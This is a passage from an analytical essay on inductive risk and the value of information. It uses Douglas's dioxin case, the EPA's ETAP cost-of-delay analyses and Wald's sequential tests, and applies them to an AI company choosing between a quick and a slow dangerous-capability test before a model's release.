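*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises a more practical difficulty. Scientists make many choices that could be wrong before they report a probability, and decision-makers usually don't see those choices. Douglas illustrates this with animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. Too many false alarms in these studies lead to needlessly strict regulation, which costs industry money, while too many misses lead to lax regulation, which harms public health.

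Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the best-known dioxin study in 1978. Pathologists have examined its slides of female rat livers at least three times: for the original paper, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Their tumour counts differed. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify all the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

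A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and one who calls them all malignant will do the reverse. Hiding the dose from the pathologists normally spreads these errors evenly between exposed and unexposed rats, but it could not do so here because they could see signs of poisoning in the livers of rats on the two higher doses, and those groups contained most of the borderline cases.

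The next choice was how to extrapolate to low doses. Rats on the lowest dose did not develop significantly more tumours than unexposed rats, but this may mean either that the dose was safe or that the study was too small to detect the harm. With 50 rats per group, a dose that gave cancer to an extra 1 percent of the rats would cause on average half an extra case, too few to detect. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set limits about 100 times higher than countries such as the United States, which assumed that some risk remains at any dose.

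A defender of Jeffrey could answer that scientists should report these uncertainties too. The pathologists could give a probability for each slide, and the toxicologists could publish results under both assumptions about low doses. This would often be an improvement. Suppose graders are reading an AI model's answers, some of which are borderline. If they count only clear cases, their test catches 50 percent of dangerous models and flags 5 percent of safe ones. If they also count borderline cases, it catches 90 percent and flags 30 percent. If a dangerous release would cost 1,000, the company must hold the model back even after a clean result on the narrow count, because the chance of danger is still 1.6 percent. After a clean result on the broad count, the chance is 0.44 percent, which is low enough to release the model. Graders who do not know the cost of a miss cannot tell which count the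 company needs, but they can report both.

Other choices leave scientists with no alternative results to report, such as which data to discard, when to stop collecting more and which of several possible experiments to run. A two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million, so nobody could run it every way and publish all the results. Douglas's argument holds for these choices, because someone has to weigh the errors before the data exist. If the decision-maker has not said how bad each error would be, the scientists will use their own judgment or follow a convention that has other judgments built into it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion, on pragmatic grounds, for scientists who advise policymakers.

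Douglas limits the role of values. The consequences of an error affect how much evidence a scientist should require, but they are never themselves evidence, and wanting a hypothesis to be true is still a bad reason to believe it. In the running example, the harm from a dangerous release should change the threshold and the design of the test but not the 3 percent prior, because raising the prior as well would count the same harm twice.

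### When a miss would be catastrophic

The method seems to break down if a mistake could be catastrophic. As the cost of a dangerous release grows, the threshold *F*/(*M* + *F*) shrinks towards zero. At a cost of 1 million, a clean result would justify release only if the test missed at most about one in 6,000 dangerous models. If the cost has no limit, any possibility of danger is enough reason to hold the model back, so no study with a miss rate above zero could justify releasing it.

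Some people accept this conclusion as plain caution. It resembles the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, under which the decision-maker minimises the worst possible loss. If no test is run, following minimax means holding the model back, because the worst loss in the table is then 5 instead of 100. This is true whether the probability of danger is 3 percent or one in a million. Jeffrey calls minimax an unprofitable extreme of caution as a general rule. He allows that maximum caution is wise under some conditions, but adds that nobody has said what those conditions are.

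The conclusion also depends on the table's assumption that the loss from holding back a safe model never exceeds 5. Delay and refusal can also do serious harm. Patients with pancreatic cancer may die because a regulator approves a useless drug or because it rejects a good one, which is why Montazerhodjat and Lo assign a loss to both errors and to the length of the trial. Holding back a safe AI model could delay a defence against cyberattacks or let a less careful rival take the lead. Douglas similarly argues, in the case of dioxins, that giving one side's losses no weight is implausible.

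Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is certain to cause a catastrophe, and that holding back a safe one has a probability *q* of leading to an equally large one. As the catastrophe grows, it dominates the costs of both errors, so its size cancels out and the threshold approaches *q*/(1 + *q*) instead of zero. If *q* is 1 percent, the threshold is also about 1 percent, however large the catastrophe. With a 3 percent prior, the company should still hold the model back by default. But a clean result from the test that is right 80 percent of the time would lower the chance of danger to 0.77 percent, which would now justify releasing the model.

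The other zero in the table may also be too low, because holding back a dangerous model may not prevent all the harm if another company soon releases a similar one. If 40 percent of the harm would happen anyway, holding back avoids a loss of 60 instead of 100, and the threshold rises from 4.8 to 7.7 percent. This argument is open to abuse, since every company in a race can make it about the others. If they all act on it, they may cause the harm that each said would happen anyway.

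The same caution applies to *q*. If a company can show only a one-in-a-million chance that holding back a safe model leads to catastrophe, the threshold is about one in a million, and no practical test is likely to clear a model with a 3 percent prior. A company that claims a higher chance should have to support it with evidence, as it would for the claim that its model is safe.

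## Comparing a quick noisy study with a slow reliable one

The company can now put a value on its two tests. The model has a 3 percent chance of being dangerous. The loss is 100 for releasing a dangerous model and 5 for holding back a safe one. Without a test, the company would release the model, at an expected loss of 3.00. The quick test is right 80 percent of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe, and its results arrive just before the release date. The slow test catches 98 percent of dangerous models and clears 95 percent of safe ones, but its results arrive eight weeks after the planned release.

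### What each test would be worth in time

With the quick test, the company releases a dangerous model with probability 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006. This error carries a loss of 100, so it adds 0.60 to the expected loss. The company holds back a safe model with probability 0.97 × 0.2 = 0.194. This error carries a loss of 5, so it adds 0.97. The total is 1.57, so the quick test is worth 3.00 − 1.57 = 1.43. The same arithmetic gives the value of the slow test, assuming for now that its result could arrive before the release.

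| Source of expected loss | No test | Quick test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Holding back a safe model | 0 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Total | 3.00 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| Value of the test | | 1.43 | 2.70 |

A perfect test would be worth 3.00. The quick test provides a little under half of that and the slow test 90 percent.

Out of 1,000 models like this one, the quick test would flag 218, of which only 24 would be dangerous. The company would delay about eight safe models for every dangerous one it caught. Acting on the flags would still be worthwhile, because eight needless delays together cost 40, while releasing a dangerous model costs 100.

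If both results arrived in time, the slow test would be at least as good as the quick one, whatever the prior and the losses. Randomly reversing about 19 percent of its flags and 17 percent of its clean results would give it the quick test's error rates, so Blackwell's theorem applies. The quick test's only advantages are that it gives a result sooner and usually costs less.

### When the slow test may be late

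If the company cannot undo the release, perhaps because it is publishing the model's weights, a result that arrives eight weeks later is worth nothing to this decision. The quick test is worth 1.43, so it is the better choice.

The release date may also slip for other reasons, so the slow test might finish in time. If the chance of that is *π*, the slow test is worth 2.70*π*, and it beats the quick test only if *π* is above 1.43/2.70, or 53 percent. Including the price of testing raises this threshold. If these values are in millions of dollars, and the quick test costs $50,000 and the slow one $500,000, the threshold is 70 percent.

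If the company can withdraw the model, a late result keeps some of its value. How much depends on reversibility, the share of the harm from a wrong decision that can still be avoided by undoing it. Call this share *s*, and suppose that withdrawing a safe model costs the same 5 as holding it back. A slow test that is certain to be late is then worth

$$0.03\times 0.98\times 100\,s-0.97\times 0.05\times 5\approx 2.94\,s-0.24$$

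The first term is the harm that withdrawal avoids when the test catches a dangerous model, and the second is the loss from withdrawing safe ones. The value equals the quick test's 1.43 when *s* is about 57 percent. When *s* is below 8 percent, the formula gives a negative value, but the test would actually be worth zero because the company would ignore a flag and leave the model on the market.

The table combines a test's chance of finishing before the deadline with any value it would still have if it finished late. It leaves out the cost of testing.

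| Share of harm that withdrawal can avoid | Value of the slow test if late | Chance of being in time above which it beats the quick test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 53% |
| 30% | 0.64 | 38% |
| 50% | 1.23 | 14% |
| 57% or more | 1.43 or more | Any chance |

Reversibility depends on when the harm would happen. If a dangerous model would cause harm evenly over a year, withdrawing it after eight weeks would avoid 85 percent of the total. The late slow test would then be worth 2.25, well above the quick test. But if the main danger is that someone uses the model in its first days to build a weapon or copy its weights, withdrawal would avoid very little of the harm, and the quick test is the better choice.

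The company must also be willing to withdraw a flagged model. If it would do so only four times in five, because customers already depend on the model, the break-even reversibility rises from 57 to 69 percent.

### When a miss costs ten times as much

Now suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost 1,000. The default is then to hold the model back. The quick test is worth 0 because it is right only 80 percent of the time, which is too unreliable to change that decision. A clean result from the slow test, however, would justify release. The slow test reduces the expected loss from 4.85 to 0.84, of which 0.60 comes from dangerous releases and 0.24 from false alarms. It is therefore worth 4.01 before any cost of delay.

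Delay is also less damaging here, because the company can still release the model later if it holds it back now. If the loss of 5 from holding back a safe model builds up evenly over a year, eight weeks of waiting causes 15 percent of it, and the slow test is still worth 3.30.

The company's default action changes when a miss costs about 162, and which side of that point the company is on matters more than the exact cost. Above it, the slow test beats the quick one even though it is eight weeks late, assuming the lost revenue builds up over a year. Just below it, the company releases the model by default, and if it cannot undo the release, the slow test is worth nothing because it comes too late. A company comparing tests should therefore settle its default action first.

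### A general form for the cost of delay

Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, worked out this kind of comparison for tests of toxic chemicals. Several of them worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has far more chemicals to assess than it can test by traditional methods. They extend the expected value of sample information to results that take time to arrive:

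$$\text{EVDSI}_j=\text{expected loss acting now}-\text{expected loss acting on study } j \text{ when it reports}$$

$$\text{CoD}_j=\text{EVISI}_j-\text{EVDSI}_j$$

$$\text{ENBS}_j=\text{EVDSI}_j-\text{CoT}_j$$

EVDSI is the expected value of delayed sample information, and EVISI is the expected value of the same information if it arrived immediately. The cost of delay (CoD) is EVISI minus EVDSI, the value lost because the result arrives later. Subtracting the cost of testing (CoT) from EVDSI gives the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS).

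In the running example, suppose withdrawal can avoid 60 percent of the harm and a dangerous release again costs 100. The slow test would be worth 2.70 at once but is worth 1.52 after the delay, so its cost of delay is 1.18. Even after the delay, it is worth slightly more than the quick test, which is worth 1.43. But the slow test costs 0.50 to run and the quick test costs 0.05, so the quick test has the higher net benefit, 1.38 compared with 1.02.

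### A one-year test and a five-year test

Hagiwara and colleagues illustrate the framework with two hypothetical tests of a chemical's toxicity in a population of 350 million. Test A takes one year and costs $5,000, and it leaves a range in which the highest plausible toxicity is 10,000 times the lowest. Test B takes five years and costs $5 million, and it narrows that range to a factor of 100. New rules need another two years to take effect. The calculation covers 20 years and uses a discount rate of 5 percent a year and a value of $8.8 million per life.

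The value of each test depends on how the regulator makes decisions. A "target-risk" regulator cuts exposure by 90 percent if it is 95 percent sure that the average lifetime risk of death is above a target, here one in 10 million. Otherwise, it leaves exposure as it is.

There are three scenarios. In scenario 1, the chemical's toxicity could lie anywhere within seven orders of magnitude. In scenario 2, earlier evidence has narrowed this range to five. Scenario 3 has the same total uncertainty as scenario 1, but about half of it concerns how much of the chemical people take in, which neither test measures.

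| Target-risk regulator | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, value at once | $31,414m | $183m | $22m |
| Test B, value at once | $36,704m | $2,257m | $9,886m |
| Test A, value after delay | $28,855m | $168m | $20m |
| Test B, value after delay | $23,110m | $1,421m | $6,225m |
| Chance that Test A leads to regulation | 5.7% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Chance that Test B leads to regulation | 18.8% | 9.6% | 0.7% |

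Test B would be worth more in every scenario if both tests gave results at once. When the delay is included, Test A is worth more in scenario 1 ($28.9 billion versus $23.1 billion), but Test B is still worth more in the other two.

Because this regulator does nothing until it has a test result, delay removes 8 percent of Test A's value and 37 percent of Test B's in every scenario. Test B therefore comes out ahead only if, with immediate results from both, it would be worth at least 1.46 times as much as Test A. That ratio is only 1.17 in scenario 1, but about 12 in scenario 2 and about 450 in scenario 3.

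These ratios differ so much because Test A often leaves the regulator unable to decide. Like the spot check of the filter, it is informative but seldom changes the decision. In scenario 1, a regulator with perfect knowledge would regulate 35 percent of such chemicals. Test A leads to regulation in only 5.7 percent of cases, but those are the most dangerous chemicals and account for most of the harm. Extremely toxic chemicals are rarer in scenario 2, so Test A, with its wide margin of error, almost never puts the risk clearly above the target. In scenario 3, uncertainty about exposure remains after either test, and only Test B is ever precise enough to make up for it.

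Test A has the higher return on investment, which is the net benefit divided by the cost of testing. For $5 million, a regulator can run one Test B or 1,000 Test As. In scenario 2, Test B would yield about $1.4 billion and the 1,000 Test As about $168 billion in total. This comparison matters to an agency with a fixed budget, thousands of untested chemicals and enough staff to act on the results. A company deciding about one model has much less use for it and should compare net benefits. Test B gave the higher return on investment in scenario 3 when Hagiwara and colleagues raised the target risk to one in a million.

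A "benefit-risk" regulator weighs the health costs of a chemical against the cost of controlling it, and can always choose some level of control. In scenario 1 it would cut exposure by 73 percent without any test. In the model, waiting for a test postpones that cut. The postponement costs $13.5 billion with Test B, more than the $11.3 billion that its result would be worth at once, so the test is worth *minus* $2.3 billion. Test A is worth $7.0 billion. Perfect knowledge of the chemical's toxicity would also have a negative value if it took five years. In scenario 2 the regulator would cut exposure by only 24 percent without a test, so waiting costs less and Test B comes out slightly ahead, at $701 million to $646 million. (The article's text gives other figures for this regulator's immediate values and delay costs in scenario 1, but only those in its table add up.)

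Negative values are consistent with Good's theorem, which applies only when gathering evidence causes no loss. Here, the loss comes from leaving people exposed while the test runs. A regulator could avoid most of this loss by provisionally cutting exposure, then adjusting the limit when the result comes in. An AI company can likewise restrict a model's use during a slow test.

Hagiwara and colleagues also explain that precision matters most to the benefit-risk regulator when the risk is neither clearly very low nor clearly very high. Test B is most likely to be the better choice in these cases, because a more exact answer is more likely to change how strict the controls should be. At either extreme, both tests lead to the same action, so the earlier one is better.

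### Five days or two years of animal testing

Fewer than a quarter of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce have traditional toxicity or epidemiological data, according to EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*. The agency had developed a faster procedure, the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP), and it used the framework to assess whether the procedure's speed made up for its greater uncertainty.

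*The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product* (Harrill, 2024) describes a design in which researchers give rats a chemical for five days and measure gene activity in 12 tissues. They identify the dose below which there are no coordinated changes in gene activity, convert it to a human dose and divide by safety factors, which together came to 300 for one fluorinated chemical. The result is a daily dose unlikely to harm people over a lifetime. The traditional procedure is meant to produce the same kind of figure but uses a two-year rodent study and a full health assessment.

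| | Five-day study | Two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| Total time, with assessment | Under 1 year | 8 years |
| Cost | About $200,000 | About $4 million |
| Uncertainty | Modestly greater | Modestly less |

The five-day study is more accurate than its length suggests. For chemicals tested both ways, the two methods' estimates of the harmful dose correlated at 0.91. The typical gap between them was about as large as the variation expected between repeated studies.

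The analysis covered 360 scenarios, half for each type of regulator. They differed in exposure, population, health costs, control costs, the time each study takes and other factors. For the benefit-risk regulator, the five-day study was better in 82 percent of scenarios, and neither study was worth running in the other 18 percent. For the target-risk regulator, the five-day study was better in 89 percent of scenarios when judged by net benefit and in 99 percent when judged by return. These two shares seem to leave out the 7 percent of scenarios in which no testing was best, because 99 and 7 add up to more than 100.

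The shares are not probabilities, because the scenarios were not a random sample of the chemicals the EPA will face, and 342 of the 360 were variations on 18 baseline cases. The baseline results are more informative because they show when each study is the better choice. The table gives net benefits over 20 years, in billions of dollars, for chemicals with a medium spread of exposure across the population.

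| Average exposure | Benefit-risk, five-day | Benefit-risk, two-year | Target-risk, five-day | Target-risk, two-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.9 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 100.9 | −25.9 | 217 | 135 |
| High | −9.8 | −849 | 1,403 | 669 |

At medium exposure, the target-risk regulator would value the two-year study at $314 billion and the five-day study at $227 billion if both results came at once. Delay removes 57 percent of the two-year study's value and 4 percent of the five-day study's, so the five-day study ends up worth more. At low exposure, the two-year study would be worth about nine times as much as the five-day study if both results came at once, and it is still worth more after eight years of waiting. The pattern is the same as in Hagiwara and colleagues' scenario 2.

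At high exposure, neither study has a positive value for the benefit-risk regulator. The expected harm is so large that the regulator should control the chemical immediately, and even the five-day study would delay control for too long.

### What the EPA's reviewers objected to

The EPA was assessing its own product with its own framework, and five of the eight people who wrote the final report, *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024), had also worked on the 2022 paper. An outside panel reviewed a draft in 2023. In *Report of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Board of Scientific Counselors* (EPA Board of Scientific Counselors, 2023), the panel found the approach generally sound and agreed that the five-day study did better under the assumptions made. But it thought that much of the result followed from how the EPA had set up the comparison. A study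 that costs a fraction as much and gives nearly the same answer years earlier would be expected to do better.

The panel found that time and testing costs affected the result most, and asked the EPA to justify the eight years assumed for the traditional assessment. A streamlined version might take six. A 90-day animal study might be a better compromise than either option, and leaving it out could have biased the comparison. According to EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Panel Virtual Meeting Summary* (2024), some members also thought the 20-year horizon was arbitrary. The final analysis included total times of 6 and 14 years for the traditional procedure and horizons of 40 and 75 years, and the shares reported above reflect these variations.

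A longer horizon helps slow studies, because a few years of delay take up a smaller share of it, but it may not help enough. In Hagiwara and colleagues' scenario 1, with the target-risk regulator and a 5 percent discount rate, Test A beats Test B over any horizon. To make up for its delay, Test B must be worth 1.46 times as much as Test A, falling to 1.22 times as the horizon lengthens, but it is worth only 1.17 times as much.

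The panel's objection to the prior is more serious. The analysis assumed that nothing was known about a chemical's toxicity before the study, but most chemicals have some relevant data, such as a measured lethal dose or an estimate from similar molecules. Such evidence narrows the prior and could change which study is worth more. In the illustrative example, narrowing the range of toxicity from seven orders of magnitude to five made the slower test the better one for both regulators.

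The draft also had weak evidence for how noisy the five-day study is. It derived one measure of the study's uncertainty from 12 chemicals, compared with 600 for the traditional study. The error rates of new methods are often the least well-known input, and underestimating them directly favours the new method. However, the EPA added extra uncertainty to the five-day study in some scenarios, which the panel considered conservative.

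The calculation left out some differences between the studies. Gene activity can show the dose at which something changes, but not which disease would follow. The two-year study records damage to organs, which may help with later decisions about treatment or about similar chemicals. The panel asked the EPA to acknowledge the loss of this information, and warned against treating the result as support for abandoning traditional assessments elsewhere. It also pointed out that a more exact estimate of the safe dose has little value if a regulator would require the best available filter after either study.

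Others have since used the framework to argue for even less testing. Simon, Ryman and Becker (2024), in *Value of information case study strongly supports use of the Threshold*, applied it to a default exposure limit that regulators can use for a chemical without testing it. Two of the three work for the American Chemistry Council, an industry association. Their conclusion may be right for many chemicals, but an analysis in which delay is the largest cost will tend to favour the fastest method, so the estimate of how often that method is wrong needs the closest check.

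### The shelf life of a finding

So far each study has informed a single decision. Many findings inform a series of similar decisions, such as a doctor's choice of drug for each new patient, and a slow study comes too late for the early ones. Health economists used to estimate a trial's value by multiplying its value per patient by the number of future patients not enrolled in the trial. Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient*, showed that this overestimates the value, because patients treated before the result is available cannot benefit from it. The calculation should leave out everyone treated during recruitment, follow-up and analysis.

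This correction lowers the value of any trial. When recruitment is slow, a larger trial takes longer and leaves fewer patients who can benefit from its result. Eckermann and Willan conclude that fewer trials are worthwhile than the older method suggests, and that the best trials are smaller.

Findings about AI models have a shelf life too. If a study takes *t* months, its finding stops applying after *S* months, and *n* similar decisions come up each month, then a value of *v* per decision gives a total of

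$$v\,n\,(S-t)$$

If a new version replaces a model after six months, a four-month study of that model can inform decisions for only the last two months, while a one-month study can inform them for the last five. The longer study is better only if it improves each decision at least 2.5 times as much.

Suppose organisations decide at a steady rate whether to adopt a new model. They all have the same prior and losses as the company in the running example, and none can undo its choice. An evaluator can offer them one of three tests. The last two columns show the average value per decision over the model's whole life, including decisions made before the test results are available.

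| Test | Value to a decision made after it reports | Model superseded after 6 months | Model superseded after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, right 80% of the time | 1.43 | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| 2 months, right 90% of the time | 2.22 | 1.48 | 2.03 |
| 4 months, as accurate as the slow test | 2.70 | 0.90 | 2.25 |

The most accurate test is the best of the three for the longer-lived model but the worst for the short-lived one, for which the two-month test is best. Evaluators who expect developers to replace their models more often should therefore run shorter studies, even if that means more errors.

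The time a study will take is usually uncertain as well. Hall, Edlin and colleagues (2012), in *Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information*, simulated a hypothetical trial of a breast cancer drug in 2,000 women. The trial could report only after 388 of them had relapsed or died, so it would take longer if the drug worked. A safety study that waits for a fixed number of incidents would have the same problem, because a safe model would produce them slowly. Hall and colleagues note that the trial might not report within the useful life of the drug, in which case its value would be negative.

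An evaluator who is unsure when a study will report should work out its value for each possible date and then average those values. For example, if a model has a six-month life and a study is equally likely to take two or ten months, there is an even chance that the results will be available for the last four months. The expected share of the model's life with results available is therefore one-third. Using the study's average duration of six months would wrongly put that share at zero.

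A finding can also stay useful for a shorter or longer time than the model stays in use. A trick for getting past a model's safeguards may stop working after the next update, in which case a study of it is useful for only weeks. A flaw in a training method can affect every model the developer trains that way. A four-month study of that flaw might inform decisions for years, even if the first model it examined is off the market when the result comes out.

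## Staging the tests or postponing the decision

The company in the running example has more options than committing to one of the two tests. It can run the quick test first and use the result to decide what to do next. It can also move the release date, release the model to a few customers, or release it to everyone and keep testing. Each of these plans gives the company some of the slow test's reliability without always requiring an eight-week wait.

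### Running the slow test only after a flag

Staged testing means running a quick test on everything and a more reliable one only when the first result warrants it. Here the company runs the quick test and releases the model if the result is clean. If the test flags a danger, the company holds the model for eight weeks, runs the slow test and acts on the result. A funder can screen research ideas in a similar way.

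Suppose each week of holding a model adds a loss of *c*, whether the model is dangerous or safe, on top of any loss from the final decision. The quick test flags 21.8 percent of models, so the expected loss from holding is 0.218 × 8*c*, or 1.74*c*. The company can still make three kinds of error.

| Error | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The quick test misses a dangerous model | 0.03 × 0.2 × 100 | 0.60 |
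| The slow test clears a dangerous model that the quick test flagged | 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 100 | 0.05 |
| Both tests flag a safe model | 0.97 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 5 | 0.05 |

The expected loss is therefore 0.70 + 1.74*c* from staging, 0.30 + 8*c* from always waiting for the slow test, and 1.57 from using the quick test alone, which has no *c* term because nobody waits.

| Cost of holding, per week | Quick test alone | Staged | Always wait for the slow test |
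|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 1.57 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| 0.30 | 1.57 | 1.22 | 2.70 |
| 0.60 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 5.10 |

Staging is the best of the three when *c* is between about 0.06 and 0.50. If the loss of 5 from holding back a safe model builds up evenly over a year, *c* is about 0.10, well inside that range. A value near 0.50 would mean the model loses most of its worth in its first ten weeks, perhaps because a rival is about to launch a better one. Waiting eight weeks would then lose almost as much as never releasing the model, so the company might as well act on the quick test's flag.

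Staging also saves on testing, because the company pays for the slow test in only about one case in five. If the quick test costs 0.05 and the slow one 0.50, as before, staging is best for almost any weekly cost up to 0.44. The release date still has to be movable, but the company will keep to it 78 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the two tests make their errors independently, so that a safe model flagged by the quick test is no more likely than any other safe model to fail the slow one. That may be wrong, because a model that talks fluently about dangerous chemistry but cannot give usable help might fail both. The slow test flags 5 percent of safe models and the quick test flags 20 percent, so at most a quarter of the safe models flagged by the quick test can also fail the slow one. If a quarter do, the loss from staging rises to 0.89 + 1.74*c*, and staging is best only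 when *c* is between about 0.09 and 0.39. At a weekly cost of 0.10, it is then only slightly better than always waiting.

Staging loses nothing, however, if the slow test tends to miss the same dangerous models as the quick test, because the company has already released those models without running the slow test.

Most of the loss that remains under staging, 0.60 out of 0.70, comes from dangerous models that the quick test misses. The company can reduce this loss by lowering the quick test's cutoff. Suppose the test then catches 95 percent of dangerous models but flags half of the safe ones. It would be a poor test on its own, with an expected loss of about 2.6, barely better than no test. But using it as a first stage brings the loss down to 0.33 + 4.11*c*. At a weekly cost of 0.10, the loss is 0.74, compared with 0.87 for the original cutoff. A first stage should therefore have few misses,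 even if it raises many false alarms, because the slow test will correct most of the false alarms but none of the misses.

Staging can also be the wrong choice when the stakes are high. If the loss from a dangerous release is 1,000, staging with the original cutoff has an expected loss of 6.53, before counting any loss from holding the model back. Holding it back without running any test has an expected loss of only 4.85. Staging does worse because it releases the model after a clean result on the quick test, which is not strong enough evidence to justify release at those stakes.

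### Ending a test early

The slow test may not always need eight weeks. Suppose it consists of sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. A session succeeds 30 percent of the time if the model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is safe. If the company fixes the number of sessions in advance, it needs 54 to keep misses to 2 percent and false alarms to 5 percent, and it should flag the model if 10 or more succeed. But if the first three all succeed, the company has little reason to run the other 51.

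Abraham Wald developed a rule for when to stop testing as part of research on inspecting military supplies during the Second World War, and published it in 1945. In Wald's sequential test, the evaluator keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The evaluator flags the model if the ratio reaches an upper boundary *A*, clears it if the ratio falls to a lower boundary *B*, and otherwise runs another session.

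The boundaries follow from the error rates. Let *α* be the false alarm rate and *β* the miss rate. Any series of sessions that ends at the upper boundary is at least *A* times as probable with a dangerous model as with a safe one. Adding up all such series, the chance of flagging a dangerous model, 1 − *β*, must be at least *A* times the chance of flagging a safe one, *α*. So *A* can be no higher than (1 − *β*)/*α*. The same reasoning for clean results shows that *B* can be no lower than *β*/(1 − *α*). Wald used these limits as the boundaries:

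$$A=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=\frac{0.98}{0.05}=19.6\qquad B=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}=\frac{0.02}{0.95}\approx 0.021$$

The last session usually carries the ratio a little past a boundary, so the error rates are close but not exactly equal to the targets. In this example, three successes in a row are enough to flag the model, and 16 failures in a row are enough to clear it.

By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 30 sessions on average if the model is safe and 18 if it is dangerous, compared with 54 for the fixed version. The true averages are slightly higher, again because of the overshoot. The test needs fewer sessions on average because a fixed sample has to be large enough for the unclear cases, while in most cases the evidence strongly supports one conclusion much sooner. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, when observations are independent and there are only two possible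 states, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average in either state.

An evaluator cannot get the same saving by checking an ordinary significance test after every session, because each check adds to the overall chance of a false alarm. Wald's boundaries account for the repeated checks.

The saving is an average, and some runs will need more than 54 sessions. A company with a fixed deadline should therefore also set a maximum number of sessions and decide in advance what to do if the ratio is still between the boundaries when time runs out.

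If 54 sessions take eight weeks, the sequential version takes about 4.4 weeks on average. The expected loss from always waiting for the slow test then falls from 0.30 + 8*c* to 0.30 + 4.4*c*. The expected loss from staging also falls, to 0.70 + 0.94*c*. When *c* is 0.10, running the sequential test on every model has a slightly lower expected loss than staging, 0.75 compared with 0.79. Staging becomes the better plan when *c* is above about 0.11. A company choosing between a quick test and a slow one should therefore ask whether the slow test could stop early, since this may reduce the expected loss more than adding a second test would.

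### Postponing as a way to buy information

When the company holds the model for testing, it accepts the expense of the test and the delay in exchange for a chance to make a better decision. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in a separate paper, explained why that chance matters most when one of the actions is irreversible.

Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area that could be developed now or later. Developing it now destroys it permanently, while preserving it leaves both options open. If the planner expects to learn more about the area's value, preserving it has an extra benefit, which Arrow and Fisher called "quasi-option value". The planner should therefore require a larger benefit from development, even if the planner is not averse to risk. Henry called the same phenomenon the "irreversibility effect" and showed that planners who replace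 uncertain future values with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often.

The company would make this mistake if it were about to publish the model's weights and compared only releasing now with never releasing. It would release, because releasing now has an expected loss of 3.00 and never releasing has one of 4.85. Waiting eight weeks for the slow test has an expected loss of 1.10 at a weekly cost of 0.10, or 1.60 with the price of the test included. The company would therefore lose 1.40 more on average than if it waited for the test.

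The option value comes entirely from what the company might learn while it waits. If nobody tests the model in those eight weeks, and nothing else happens that could change the decision, the delay loses 0.80 and brings no benefit. Waiting can also close off options. A patient may die before a trial's results are available, and a model that could have helped to fix a security flaw may arrive after attackers have exploited the flaw. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever action keeps more options open, and in such cases that may be the action that looks bolder.

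### Adopt, adopt with a trial, or delay with a trial

Health economists have worked out how to include these costs. An agency deciding whether to pay for a new treatment often has evidence that the treatment is probably, but not certainly, worthwhile. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (Eckermann and Willan, 2007), on health technology assessment, describes three choices. The agency can adopt the treatment without further evidence, adopt it and run a trial, or delay the decision and run a trial.

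*The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment* (Eckermann and Willan, 2008) shows that the option value of delay can be estimated as the expected value of sample information. If adoption is irreversible, the agency should delay and run a trial when that value exceeds the expected costs of the information, including the benefit that patients go without while they wait. In the running example, the slow test is worth 2.70 and costs 0.50, so a company that cannot undo its release should wait eight weeks if each week of delay costs less than about 0.27.

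If the decision is reversible, adopting the treatment while running a trial may be the best choice, because patients get the treatment in the meantime. But reversing a decision has its own costs, such as retraining doctors and moving patients to another drug. Eckermann and Willan show that these costs lower the value of a trial run after adoption, because the agency is less likely to find reversal worthwhile and gains less when it does reverse.

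The same thing happens in the running example. The company can release the model, run the slow test and withdraw the model if the test flags it. Suppose a dangerous model would do its harm evenly over a year, so withdrawing it after eight weeks avoids 85 percent of the harm. The expected loss is 0.75, compared with 1.10 for waiting, so the company should release the model and then test it. Suppose also that withdrawing any model, dangerous or safe, adds a loss of *R* from refunds and disruption. The slow test flags 7.8 percent of models, so the expected loss rises by 0.078*R*, and waiting is better once *R* is above about 4.5. If *R* were above about 29, the company would leave even a flagged model on the market, and a test after release would have no value for this decision.

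Releasing with a test is better for the company than waiting only if a withdrawal would avoid more than 73 percent of the total harm, assuming the withdrawal costs nothing extra. This threshold rises to 86 percent if the withdrawal costs an extra 5 and to 99 percent if it costs an extra 10. An expensive withdrawal therefore strengthens the case for waiting, even when the harm is almost fully reversible.

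The company could combine these choices with staging by releasing the model after a clean quick test and still running the slow test. The clean result leaves a 0.77 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If withdrawing the model added no cost and the harm were spread over a year, the later test would be worth 0.0077 × 0.98 × 85 − 0.9923 × 0.05 × 5, or about 0.39 for each model that has passed the quick test, which is less than its price of 0.50. The test would be worthwhile if its price fell below 0.39, or if the result would also inform decisions about the next model.

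### What a limited release buys

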